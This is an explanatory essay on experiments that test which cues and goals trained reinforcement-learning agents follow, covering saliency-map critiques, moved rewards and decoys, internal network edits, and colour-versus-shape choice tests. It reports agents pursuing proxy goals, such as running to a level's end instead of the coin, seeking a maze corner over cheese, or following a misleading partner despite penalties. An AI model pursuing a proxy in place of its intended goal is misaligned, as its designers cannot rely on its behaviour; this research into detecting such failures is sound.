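Someone who only watched would conclude that both agents go to the pill, and would be wrong about A. An agent that ignores the pill will still reach it about half the time, because the floor happens to point the right way, so the 53.6% does not mean that A is half guided by the pill. Moving the pill shows only that A does not follow it. To learn what A does follow, the researchers had to think of the floor, which was easy in a maze they had built themselves. They warn that finding the confounding feature can be much harder than discovering that there is one.

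These percentages describe many runs, so they may not answer a question about a single episode. Suppose A has just turned left on the left floor and taken the pill there. Where would it have gone if the pill had been at the other end and everything else had been the same? This is a counterfactual question, because it concerns a change to something that has already happened. The answer is almost certainly "left again", since A goes left on that floor 99.6% of the time wherever the pill is. A reader who took the 53.6% as the answer would wrongly think A is erratic.

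An agent can also create a confounder by its own movements. In another of the mazes, a patch of floor at the start shows which way to turn at the end of a wide corridor, where the agent can no longer see the patch. Déletang and colleagues compared an agent that had internal memory with one that had none, and both turned the right way at least 97% of the time. The agent without memory did this by walking along the wall on the side it would need, so that its position stored the information. When the researchers pushed the agents to the opposite wall, the one with memory still turned correctly 99.6% of the time, while the one without did so in 10.7% of runs after one cue and 0.4% after the other.

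### One episode in the gated rooms

Counterfactual questions are easy to answer in a simulator. A run depends only on its starting state and a random seed, so a researcher can rewind to any step, change one thing and let the run continue with the same seed. A biologist cannot do this with a warbler, and researchers sometimes cannot do it with an agent, for example because it acts in the real world or belongs to a company that limits access to it.

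Déletang and colleagues illustrate this with two identical rooms, each containing a red pill and a green pill. Each room has a gate, and one of the two gates opens at random at the start. An unknown agent goes through the open gate and takes the red pill. This suggests that the agent likes red, but the observer has seen it in only one room and can't tell whether it would also have taken red in the other.

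In the causal diagram, the agent's type (red-loving or green-loving) and the gate each have an arrow to the colour of the pill the agent takes. No arrow connects the type and the gate. The researchers trained one agent of each type to estimate how each type behaves. They assumed beforehand that the unknown agent was equally likely to be either type.

An intervention question here would be how often an agent of unknown type takes red if someone opens a particular gate. The answer is about half the time, whichever gate it is. The counterfactual question is about the agent that has just taken red, so the analyst first uses the episode as evidence about that agent. The probability that it loves red rises from 0.5 to 0.996. The analyst then changes the gate in the model and predicts the colour. If a red-lover takes red with probability 0.996 and a green-lover does so with probability 0.004, the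 chance of red is

$$0.996 \times 0.996 + 0.004 \times 0.004 \approx 0.992,$$

which agrees with the figure in the report.

This near-certainty depends heavily on the assumption that only two types of agent exist. An agent that takes red in one room and green in the other could behave identically in that one episode, but the model assigns it zero probability. Déletang and colleagues accept that such an answer requires a suitable population of reference agents, and that nobody can verify it without a simulator. Running the agent again with the other gate open, if possible, provides much better evidence.

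### Saliency maps

Many researchers have tried to find out what an agent follows by looking at how its network responds to the screen. A saliency map marks the pixels that most affect the network's output, usually as a coloured layer over a frame of the game. Some methods compute how much the output would change for a tiny change in each pixel. Others blur a small region or paint over an object, then measure how much the output changes. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) classes these maps as local explanations, meaning that each one concerns a single decision in a single state, but people have used them to support much broader claims about an agent's strategy.

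In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how well supported those claims were. From 11 papers in a pool of 90, they collected 46 claims about agents, each with saliency maps cited as evidence. All 46 treated the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only 3 of the 46 had further experimental evidence.

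Some of the claims would be hard to test. One was that an agent in a submarine game had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Another was that an agent in a racing game "celebrates in advance", based on the bright area moving from the cars to the mileage display shortly before the agent reached its target. These are close to the plausible stories that Gould and Lewontin complained about. In one of the better cases, the researchers suspected from the maps that an agent had memorised its route through Ms. Pac-Man, so they added a pellet right beside the route. The agent left the pellet and made its usual moves.

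Making a saliency map is already a small experiment, since it blurs part of the picture and records the network's output. But a blurred picture does not correspond to any state of the game, and the network was not trained on such pictures. Atrey and colleagues therefore changed the state of the game and had the game render the new screen. They used ToyBox, a reimplementation of some Atari games in which an experimenter can set the position of every object. They also restated each explanation as a claim that could turn out to be false, in the form "these objects are salient, therefore the agent has learned to represent this thing, which leads to this behaviour."

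### Changing the game in Breakout and Amidar

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. Trained agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and the ball then bounces around behind it and destroys many bricks. The tunnel is bright on saliency maps, but the brightness apparently depends on where the tunnel is on the screen. If it showed that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the bright area should move with the tunnel. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern.

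The test measured where the map was bright, not where the agent sent the ball. It shows that the map was poor evidence that the agent aims at tunnels, but the agent may still do so, or do so only for tunnels in some places. Recording the ball's path after moving the tunnel would be a more direct test.

The other two tests used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. One possible reason is that the agent used the score to keep track of where it was in a memorised routine. Amidar runs the same way every time, so an agent that repeats its moves will see the same scores at the same points. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, typically because it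 died early, so the agent seems to depend on the score in some way. But the score stayed about as salient as before, and the changes in saliency correlated only weakly with the changes in reward (between 0.041 and 0.274 for maps made by masking objects), so the maps did not show how the score mattered to the agent's play.

In the last test, enemies close to the player looked more salient to the eye, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies. Over 1,000 frames, maps made by blurring show a weak correlation between distance and saliency in the expected direction for all five enemies, between −0.19 and −0.32, so Atrey and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they report no correlation. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations shrank to between −0.13 and 0.13, and only one of the five was statistically significant. Confounding would produce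 a relationship that appears in observation and mostly disappears under intervention, but the smaller samples for four of the enemies could also have hidden a weak effect.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but cannot explain it by themselves. Their tests covered only two games and one training method, so they do not show how often such maps mislead. Their survey is perhaps more damaging, because it shows that hardly any researchers had checked the explanations they drew from these maps.

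### Later tests of explanations

A clearer case of a misleading map has since come from Pong, a simple video version of table tennis. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the two are nearly always at the same height. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reported a previously unknown misalignment in agents trained on this game. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025), importance maps highlight the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play, but the agent uses the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball is. The agent plays worse when the opponent is hidden or moves differently.

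Blüml and colleagues extended this kind of test to many games by editing the console's memory while the game runs. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is coming towards the agent. They also had about 130 people each learn one of 15 games and then play an altered version of it. People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. The pixel-based agents mostly did much worse on the altered versions, and even those trained with IMPALA, the method that coped best, lost more than half their performance in 10 of the 15. The human results make it unlikely that the agents did worse just because the altered games were harder. But a lower score shows only that the agent relied on something the change disturbed, and few of the changes identify the cue as precisely as the one in Pong. *JAXtari* (2026) makes such experiments easier to run by presenting rewritten Atari-style games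 whose rules a researcher can change in a few lines of code.

Saliency maps are more useful when researchers use them to choose an experiment. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added up the saliency on each object across many frames. In Breakout, the bricks accounted for about 60% of the total in agents trained with DQN or QR-DQN and about 20% in agents trained with A2C or PPO. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents failed almost completely at some points in training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the score display and the wall, which altered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. In this case the maps correctly predicted which agents would fail, but the evidence that those agents relied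 on the bricks' appearance comes from the colour change and its control.

Researchers now apply the same reasoning to explanations that do not involve pixels. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) randomly disturbs an agent's actions while it runs and measures the effect on its total reward, which is close to a biologist's consequence test. It then fits a simpler causal model that should respond to such disturbances as the real system does. *D'BEAST* (2026) explains a driving agent's choice by identifying bad experiences in its training log that made it less likely to choose the alternative. It tests this explanation by removing those experiences and checking whether the agent now chooses the alternative. As a control, it removes the same number of other bad experiences, which should leave the choice unchanged.

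Even a good experiment of this kind tests only an explanation's predictions, because nobody has a complete account of why a trained network acts as it does. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, consider this missing account the main obstacle to validating explanation methods. They rebuilt the Atari console as a program whose every step is known and whose gradients can be computed, so researchers can try a method on it and compare the output with the true mechanism. This could expose a bad method, but a method that works on the console might still fail on a trained agent.

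## What does moving the reward or adding a decoy show?

If the coin agent is pursuing the coin, it should change course when someone moves the coin. Langosco's group made such changes in three simple games after training. Other researchers have tried decoys, which look like the rewarded object but do not bring the usual benefit. These are cue tests, like putting a model egg in a warbler's nest.

Not every altered level makes a useful test. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define which ones do. Suppose that the designers reward a goal $R$ and that $\tilde R$ is a proxy for it. Write $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect on level $\theta$, with later rewards counting slightly less. The level is *non-distinguishing* if

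$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

which means that every policy that is best at pursuing the proxy is also best at earning the real reward. A coin level with the coin at the far right is like this, because the quickest way to the end is also the quickest way to the coin. A level is *distinguishing* if at least one of the best policies for the proxy falls short on the real reward.

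Moving the coin to the middle usually makes a level distinguishing, but an agent can still collect the moved coin without following it. Of two agents that simply run right, one may jump over the coin and the other may run into it.

### The coin and the end wall

In the test levels of the coin game, CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues put the coin at a random place that the agent could reach. They counted a run as goal misgeneralization when the agent missed the coin but still got to the end of the level. To allow for accidental collisions, they also worked out how often an agent would touch a coin that was invisible to it. An agent that picked up the visible coin in 30% of runs, for example, would show no sign of interest in coins if it ran into invisible ones just as often.

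Even the agent that had only seen the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than this baseline, so the sight of the coin may have influenced where the agent went. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network that had memory. Over ten training runs, with each agent tested on 1,000 episodes, their agents earned nearly the same average reward whether or not the coin was visible. Saying that the agent ignores the coin is therefore a good approximation, though perhaps not exactly true of every agent trained this way.

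An agent might also skip a coin because it is awkward to reach. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) considers a coin placed directly in front of the agent as a test of intention. If the agent was travelling to the end of the level to get the coin, it should stop doing so once the coin is guaranteed. The standard agent carries on to the end, so on this definition it did not intend to get the coin. The test requires the game to continue after the agent touches the coin, whereas in Langosco's training levels touching it ended the episode.

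An agent that ignores the coin may have learned to go to the wall at the right-hand end, because the coin always lay beside it in training. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. An agent seeking the wall should stop there or come back after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and it went through and kept going every time.

This is good evidence that the wall is not the agent's destination, but it does not show that the agent has one. Moving right was nearly always useful in training, so the agent may just press right whenever nothing blocks it, or it may be moving away from where it started. A mirror-image level, with the start at the right and open ground to the left, would help to distinguish these explanations. An agent that moves away from its starting point would run left, while one that goes right would stay against the nearest wall.

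The critic, which estimates future reward, had instead learned to assign value to the end of the level, not the coin. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, the coin made no significant difference to its estimates at any stage. Saliency maps of the critic had been less clear, since they highlighted the end wall and sometimes the coin too. In a typical run with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the agent kept going.

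The policy and the critic shared most of their network and trained on the same games, but they learned different proxies. Someone who used the critic's estimates to infer the agent's goal would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall. The critic does not choose the actions, and the policy can run without it after training.

### The cheese in the corner

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. This test made the agent choose between the look of the cheese and its usual location, whereas another version, with a yellow gem and a red line, made it choose between two visual cues.

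This result shows more than the one from CoinRun, because a habit of pressing right and up would leave a mouse stuck in the first dead end. The mouse also could not have memorised the routes, because the mazes were new. It must have some way of finding a path to the corner, which makes it more natural to describe the corner as its target. The experiment does not settle whether "the corner" means the corner of the maze or a region of the screen. Some of the mazes are smaller than others and have padding around them, so a researcher could test this by shifting a small maze within the picture and seeing where the mouse goes.

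### Useless keys and shields

In the game Keys and Chests, an agent collects keys in a maze and earns reward only for opening chests, each of which uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Langosco and colleagues then reversed the ratio, which made half the keys useless. The agent still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although this delayed its reward.

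The game displays collected keys in the top right-hand corner of the screen, and these pictures sometimes acted as an unplanned decoy: the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them. The look of a key therefore seems to trigger collecting even where there is no key to collect, much as the khaki dummies triggered shell removal in Tinbergen's gulls.

Langosco and colleagues describe the agent as having learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. The agent may instead follow a fixed order, keys first and then chests, or it may take every key as a precaution because it can't compare the number of keys with the number of chests. A maze with keys and no chests would test the last idea, because an agent that takes keys only as a precaution would have no reason to collect any there.

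Shah and colleagues found a similar habit in a game that more closely resembles the disappearance of the cuckoos. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields. If a monster runs into an agent with a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The researchers trained some agents on episodes of only 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and then let them play for 200 steps. Later in these longer episodes, the agents had often destroyed all the monsters, so shields were no longer useful. They still collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on the longer episodes.

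The short-episode agents also kept eating some apples, so they did not treat shields as all-important. Shah and colleagues place them between always preferring shields and preferring them only when there are monsters. The agents trained on long episodes serve as a control. Once the monsters had gone, they picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent that moved at random, so the game itself did not make shields hard to avoid.

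### A partner that goes the wrong way

Another of Shah and colleagues' examples uses a decoy that moves. DeepMind had trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from one episode to the next. The agent gained reward for visiting the correct next sphere and lost some for visiting a wrong one. Sometimes a bot, the "expert", visited the spheres in the correct order, and it might vanish partway through. The agent learned to follow the expert and to remember the order after the expert had gone. Following earned no reward in itself, although the agent's training included a side task of predicting where the expert was.

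The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", which looked like a partner but always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent kept following it despite the penalties and did far worse than a policy that moved at random. The agent could have noticed the mistake, because its observations included the rewards it had just received. Shah and colleagues would have liked it to follow the anti-expert at first, notice the penalty and then explore for itself.

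When its view was turned upside down for comparison, the agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This was a failure of capability, and the agent lost little because doing nothing incurs no penalties. With the anti-expert, the agent still steered skilfully around obstacles, which is why it lost so much.

Shah and colleagues describe what the agent learned in two slightly different ways. Their paper calls it imitating a demonstration, while *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), a shorter account on DeepMind's website, calls it "follow the red agent". The first description fits better, because in training the agent kept visiting spheres in the remembered order after the bot had vanished.

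A harder problem is that the agent may be pursuing the right goal but be mistaken about the partner. It may be trying to visit the spheres in the correct order and relying on the partner to know that order. The partner was never wrong in training, so the agent had no occasion to learn to distrust it. It would then follow an anti-expert just as closely as an agent that cared only about imitation. The penalties count against this explanation only if the agent had learned, while a partner was present, to treat them as a sign that the order was wrong. Removing the anti-expert after a few penalties would help test this. If the agent then explored, it had been using the penalties, but if it repeated the wrong order from memory, it had not.

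The usual definitions of goal misgeneralization do not require an answer to this. On Shah and colleagues' definition, it occurs in a test setting if three things are true:

- the system has the capabilities it would need to achieve the intended goal
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal

Behaviour is "consistent with a goal" if it can be viewed as performing a certain task well, an idea that Shah and colleagues took from Dennett. They also require capability, and provisionally count a system as capable of a task if a little further tuning would make it good at the task. Langosco and colleagues don't include this condition and require only that the agent act in a goal-directed way and earn little reward. Shah and colleagues' definition "does not require that the model has an internal representation of a goal". More recently,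 Abdel Sadek and colleagues also kept to behaviour, describing policies that behave "as if" in pursuit of the proxy. Calling the anti-expert case goal misgeneralization is therefore a claim about what the agent does, and it is compatible with several accounts of what happens inside.

### Inside a maze-solving network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) took one of the networks that Langosco's group had trained on mazes, tested its behaviour and made changes inside it. During training, the cheese could be on any free square in the five-by-five block at the top right of the maze. Going to the top-right corner brought the mouse close to the cheese, but the mouse still had to find it.

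The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of 5,239 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge and the cheese is outside its usual block. So "it goes to the corner and ignores the cheese" is a poor description of this mouse, though a fair one of the mouse that always had its cheese in one fixed place.

Three distances helped to predict whether the mouse would go for the cheese: the number of steps from the dividing point to the cheese, the straight-line distance between those same points, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. The mouse went for the cheese more often when each distance was shorter. A statistical model using all three was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursues different goals in different contexts, and that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit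 of cheese.

The evidence that the number of steps to the cheese affects the mouse's choice is better than the evidence that straight-line distance does. A mouse that only minimized travel time would respond to the number of steps and not to straight-line distance, so an effect of straight-line distance would suggest that visual nearness matters. But the two distances are closely correlated (0.886), and leaving out the straight-line distance to the cheese lowered the model's accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. In four of the twelve other networks checked, this distance had no effect or the opposite effect. The researchers say they are more cautious about this conclusion. For the number of steps, they also give an example of an intervention, in which they lengthened the path to the cheese while keeping the other two distances the same, and the mouse became far less likely to go for it.

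Mini and colleagues then looked at a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. In 11 of these channels, high values appeared wherever the cheese was. To check that these channels affected the mouse's choices, they replaced the numbers in them with numbers from a different maze and recorded whether the mouse's most likely move at the dividing point changed. Across 200 mazes, the move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

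If the channels carried only the position of the cheese, the second figure should have been close to zero. A broader measure, averaged over all the squares of 30 mazes, showed a smaller difference. The mouse's action probabilities changed by 1.26% with numbers from randomly chosen mazes and by 0.88% with numbers from mazes where the cheese was in the same place. The channels seem to track the cheese, but they also carry other information.

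Mini and colleagues also put a decoy inside the network. In one channel, they set a single number, out of the 32,768 in the layer, to a high value at a spot where there was no cheese. The mouse often went to that spot and ignored the real cheese, but it was harder to steer to spots far from its usual route to the corner. Moving the real cheese steered the mouse better than any of these edits, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

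They could also independently weaken the mouse's tendency to head for the cheese and strengthen its tendency to head for the corner. They recorded how the layer's numbers differed with and without cheese in the maze, and subtracted that difference while the mouse was running. The mouse became much less likely to head for the cheese. They calculated a similar difference from a maze with an open path to the extreme top right, and adding it made the mouse more likely to head for the corner. Doing both at once produced both effects. This supports the idea that the network has at least two tendencies that can compete. Someone who only watched the mouse might have attributed its behavior to randomness. But adding the cheese difference did not make the mouse more likely to head for the cheese, and subtracting the corner difference did not make it less likely to head for the corner.

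Mini and colleagues call the 11 channels representations of a goal. They could instead represent where the cheese is, which the rest of the network uses only some of the time. Some of the evidence fits this second reading better. Subtracting the cheese difference often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and the mouse sometimes ignored the planted signal just as it sometimes ignored real cheese. On either reading, something inside the network represents a target and guides action, which no experiment with moved cheese could show. But the experiments do not show what determines whether the mouse goes to the cheese or the corner, and a full account of its goals would have to include that.

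### Why the agents learned these habits

All these experiments tested agents after training, so they show what controls the behaviour now but much less about why training produced it. The coin agent may have learned to run right because direction was easier to learn than the look of a coin. Or the critic, whose estimates the policy learns from, may have valued the end of the level and so encouraged running right whatever the coin looked like. Moving the coin after training cannot distinguish between these explanations. Changing the training itself can help. When Langosco and colleagues placed some coins randomly during training, the agents missed the coin less often.

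Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that training can leave a proxy in place when few enough of the training levels are distinguishing. Scores run from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ is the share of training levels that are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most one point on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average score is within $\alpha$ of the best possible. If training accepts any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, it can end with this one when $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. In the coin game $\alpha$ was zero, so even perfect training could have produced either an agent that runs right or one that follows the coin. The proof does not explain why training produced the agent that runs right.

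An agent's choices may also depend on rewards from before the latest one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve trained on one object, and the other 96 trained on one and then on a second, which was occasionally the same. The researchers then gave every agent a choice between two objects, for 276 different pairs. They scored each object for each agent, and the scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs left out of the calculation. So the agents had fairly consistent preferences, even about objects they had never met in training. After the second stage, agents still favoured features of the first object, including features that the second object lacked. Two agents with the same latest reward could therefore make different choices, and a researcher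 who had only the finished agents could measure the difference but not trace it to the first stage.

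## Which cue does an agent follow when the cues disagree?

An agent trained to reach yellow lines may be following the color, the shape, or both. If the two always appear together in training, watching the agent there cannot show which one it follows. A *forced-choice test* puts the color and the shape on different objects, such as a yellow gem and a red line, and records which object the agent reaches first.

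Biologists separate the features of an egg in much the same way. The ashy-throated parrotbill, a small bird of south-western China, lays plain eggs that are white, blue or occasionally pale blue, with only one colour in each nest. The local cuckoos lay eggs in the same three colours. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2010), in *Coevolution in Action*, replaced one egg in each nest with a real or model egg, and varied its colour and size separately. In nests of blue eggs, the parrotbills responded as follows:

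| Egg placed in the nest | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Blue, parrotbill size (real egg) | 12 of 13 |
| Blue, cuckoo size (model) | 10 of 13 |
| Between blue and pale blue, parrotbill size (model) | 6 of 12 |
| Pale blue, parrotbill size (model) | 3 of 12 |
| Between pale blue and white, parrotbill size (model) | 2 of 12 |
| White, parrotbill size (real egg) | 1 of 12 |
| White, cuckoo size (model) | 1 of 13 |

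The birds accepted most blue eggs of either size and hardly any white ones. Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of size, but their direct test included only 18 natural cuckoo eggs, so size may still matter a little.

Each parrotbill judged one foreign egg, so the experiment shows which differences are enough to make a bird reject an egg, but not whether colour outweighs size. Gerard Baerends and R. H. Drent did test features against each other in herring gulls, which roll an egg back into the nest if they find it outside. According to Ruwet (1999), in *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*, they let the gulls choose between pairs of artificial eggs. Juan Delius (1984), in a review of *The Herring Gull and its Egg. Part II*, reports that size, shape, colour and speckling each made an egg more attractive. A short museum account, the University of Groningen's *Baerends'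 eggs*, claims instead that the gulls cared about shape and size but not about colour or dots. Delius is probably more reliable, since he gives the gulls' order of preference among background colours: green, brown, yellow, blue, red.

If features add up like this, the losing feature in a forced choice may still have an effect. The outcome also depends on how different the experimenter makes the two objects on each feature. An agent that prefers a yellow gem to a red line might prefer an orange line to the same gem, and it would then be hard to say whether it "prefers colour to shape".

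### A yellow gem or a red line

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, so that location could not serve as a proxy. They then put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), leaving out cases where it had to pass through the red line to get there. This suggested that the agent had learned to look for colour rather than shape. A plausible reason is that colour is present in the pixels, while a network has to learn to recognise a shape.

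Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, re-examined this result and found that the agent often couldn't see the objects. The game draws its screen at 512 by 512 pixels, but the agent receives a version shrunk to 64 by 64. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking made the line disappear about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. Objects that remained visible were one to four coloured pixels. An agent with no preference, which went to whichever object it could see and otherwise picked at random, would choose the gem about 65% of the time. Poor visibility therefore makes the 89% weaker evidence of a preference but does not fully account for it.

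Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the test so that both shapes were visible. They used small mazes without dead ends, so neither object could block the way to the other, and redrew the objects in pure colours. A training run now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. They could therefore train 100 agents that differed only in their random seed and test each one on the same 1,000 new levels.

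The researchers also measured how often agents stepped on an object by accident. An agent heading for a yellow line crossed an invisible object in about 20% of runs, so they counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference for it. To check that the agents were not confused, the researchers recorded how long each one took to reach either object. A trained agent took about 4 steps on average, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random.

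Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference. The researchers then replaced the red line with a green one. Many agents now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. If all the agents had been looking for yellow, they should have chosen the green line no more often than the red one.

### What a yellow line looks like to a network

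A network receives a colour picture as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a combination of red and green with no blue. An agent can therefore find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and nothing in training favours one answer over another as long as it finds the line. On a black background, the objects look like this:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
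|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | Visible | Visible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

An agent that relies on the green channel goes to the gem because it cannot see the red line, though to an observer it seems to prefer colour to shape. An agent that relies on the red channel likewise cannot see the green line.

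Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this explanation by training 100 new agents on black backgrounds and making them choose between a red line and a green line. The lines have the same shape, and neither is the colour of the training goal. Agents with a clear preference split roughly evenly between the two lines. Many others had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. The agents differed only in their seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels, so the channel an agent comes to rely on seems to depend on chance.

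If the explanation is right, agents that prefer the green line to the red one should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They tended to do so, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second ($R^2 = 0.56$). The relationship was fairly strong, though weaker than the researchers had expected.

Tests with finer decoys thus contradicted the plausible explanation that the agent prefers colour to shape. The original pair of objects could not have exposed the problem, because the yellow gem differed from the red line in both shape and the green channel. People see red, yellow and green as three separate colours, so they can easily overlook that the network receives yellow as a combination of red and green. Yang and colleagues guarded against a similar mistake with their parrotbills. Many birds can see ultraviolet light, so the researchers measured the light that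 the eggs reflected and calculated how it would stimulate a bird's eye. White and blue eggs differed clearly in saturation for a bird as well.

The channel explanation does not explain some results. An agent that relies on the green channel sees a green line and a yellow gem equally well, so if it consistently chooses the line, shape presumably influences its choice too. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it had learned about both colour and shape.

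A larger puzzle came from 100 agents trained to reach a red line on a black background. The line appears in only one color channel, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no goal misgeneralization. But when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and half the gem, and the researchers could not explain why. Perhaps some agents went by shape, while others avoided the yellow line because yellow includes green, which no goal in their training had contained. Researchers could help test this by offering the same red gem against a red line that gradually becomes more yellow.

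The experiment also shows that testing one agent many times can't replace testing many agents. The 102 choices in the original test are good evidence about the agent that made them, but weaker evidence about what the same training would produce next time. Langosco's group did find their result consistent across several seeds, and in the later experiment most seeds also produced agents that chose the gem. Finding rare exceptions takes far larger samples. Among 512 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A researcher who had trained ten agents would almost certainly have missed it.

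### Scoring 276 pairs of objects

Brown and Young replaced the single test pair with all possible pairs of test objects. The 12 training objects combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). For testing they added green, a circle and a hollow diamond, none of which any agent had been rewarded for reaching. Four colours and six shapes make 24 objects, which form $24 \times 23 / 2 = 276$ pairs. Each of the 108 agents in the main analysis played 100 episodes with every pair. An episode ended when the agent reached either object or had taken 200 steps.

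To summarise nearly three million episodes, they gave every object a score for each agent with the Elo system, which chess players use for ratings. If objects $A$ and $B$ have scores $V_A$ and $V_B$, the probability that the agent chooses $A$ over $B$ is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}.$$

Suppose that an agent reaches a red cross in 60 episodes, a blue ring in 20 and neither in the other 20. The method treats "neither" as a third competitor and compares the outcomes two at a time. The cross beats the ring by 60 to 20 and beats "neither" by 60 to 20, while the ring and "neither" are level. "Neither" has a fixed score of 0, so the ring also scores 0. The cross must have a score that gives it a probability of $60/80 = 0.75$ against the ring, and that score is about 191:

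$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-191/400}} \approx 0.75.$$

Some set of scores will always fit a single pair, so testing the scores requires other pairs. If the agent chooses the ring over a black plus by the same three to one, the plus scores −191. The cross is then 382 points ahead of the plus, and the formula gives a probability of 0.90 that the agent chooses the cross over the plus. An agent that usually chose the plus over the cross would have circular preferences, which no set of scores could describe.

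Brown and Young fitted the Elo scores to three-quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict the more frequent choice in the remaining quarter. They repeated this until every quarter had served as the test. The predictions were right for 89.73% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure excludes near-ties, where the agent's preference was too weak for a meaningful prediction. It is an average over almost 300 agents, because it also includes some that had trained with an unrewarded object in the maze. Delius had suggested that a scaling program might describe the gulls' egg preferences more succinctly, and the Elo scores do much the same for the agents' preferences.

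Training did not require the agents to choose this consistently between objects that they had never had to choose between before. But consistent choices do not require a goal inside the network. An agent that always headed for whichever object was brighter in the green channel would also rank objects consistently, and the Elo system would describe its choices very well.

### Why shape won this time

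Next, Brown and Young averaged each agent's scores over all objects with a given colour or shape. In agents trained on a single object, that object's shape tended to influence later choices more than its colour did. The cross had the strongest influence of any feature and black the weakest. The maze walls were also black, which may be why agents trained on black objects relied on shape.

The preferred cue varied with the training object. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Training on one feature could also make an agent value another feature more or less than usual.

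These agents mostly favoured shape, whereas the agents trained on a yellow line had seemed to favour colour. One likely reason is that the shapes were easier to see. Brown and Young's objects each filled 16 by 16 pixels, while Langosco's were sometimes a single pixel, which has no shape to recognise. But visibility cannot be the whole explanation, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek also made the shapes visible and most of their agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line.

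The choice of colours probably matters as well. The yellow gem differed from the training goal only in shape, while the red line was invisible to any agent that relied on the green channel. Brown and Young's red, blue and green each use a single channel, so none contains another. The background could matter too. On a white floor, for example, a red cross and a blue cross both appear as dark crosses in the green channel. An agent that relied on this channel would seem to prefer shape to colour because it could not tell red from blue.

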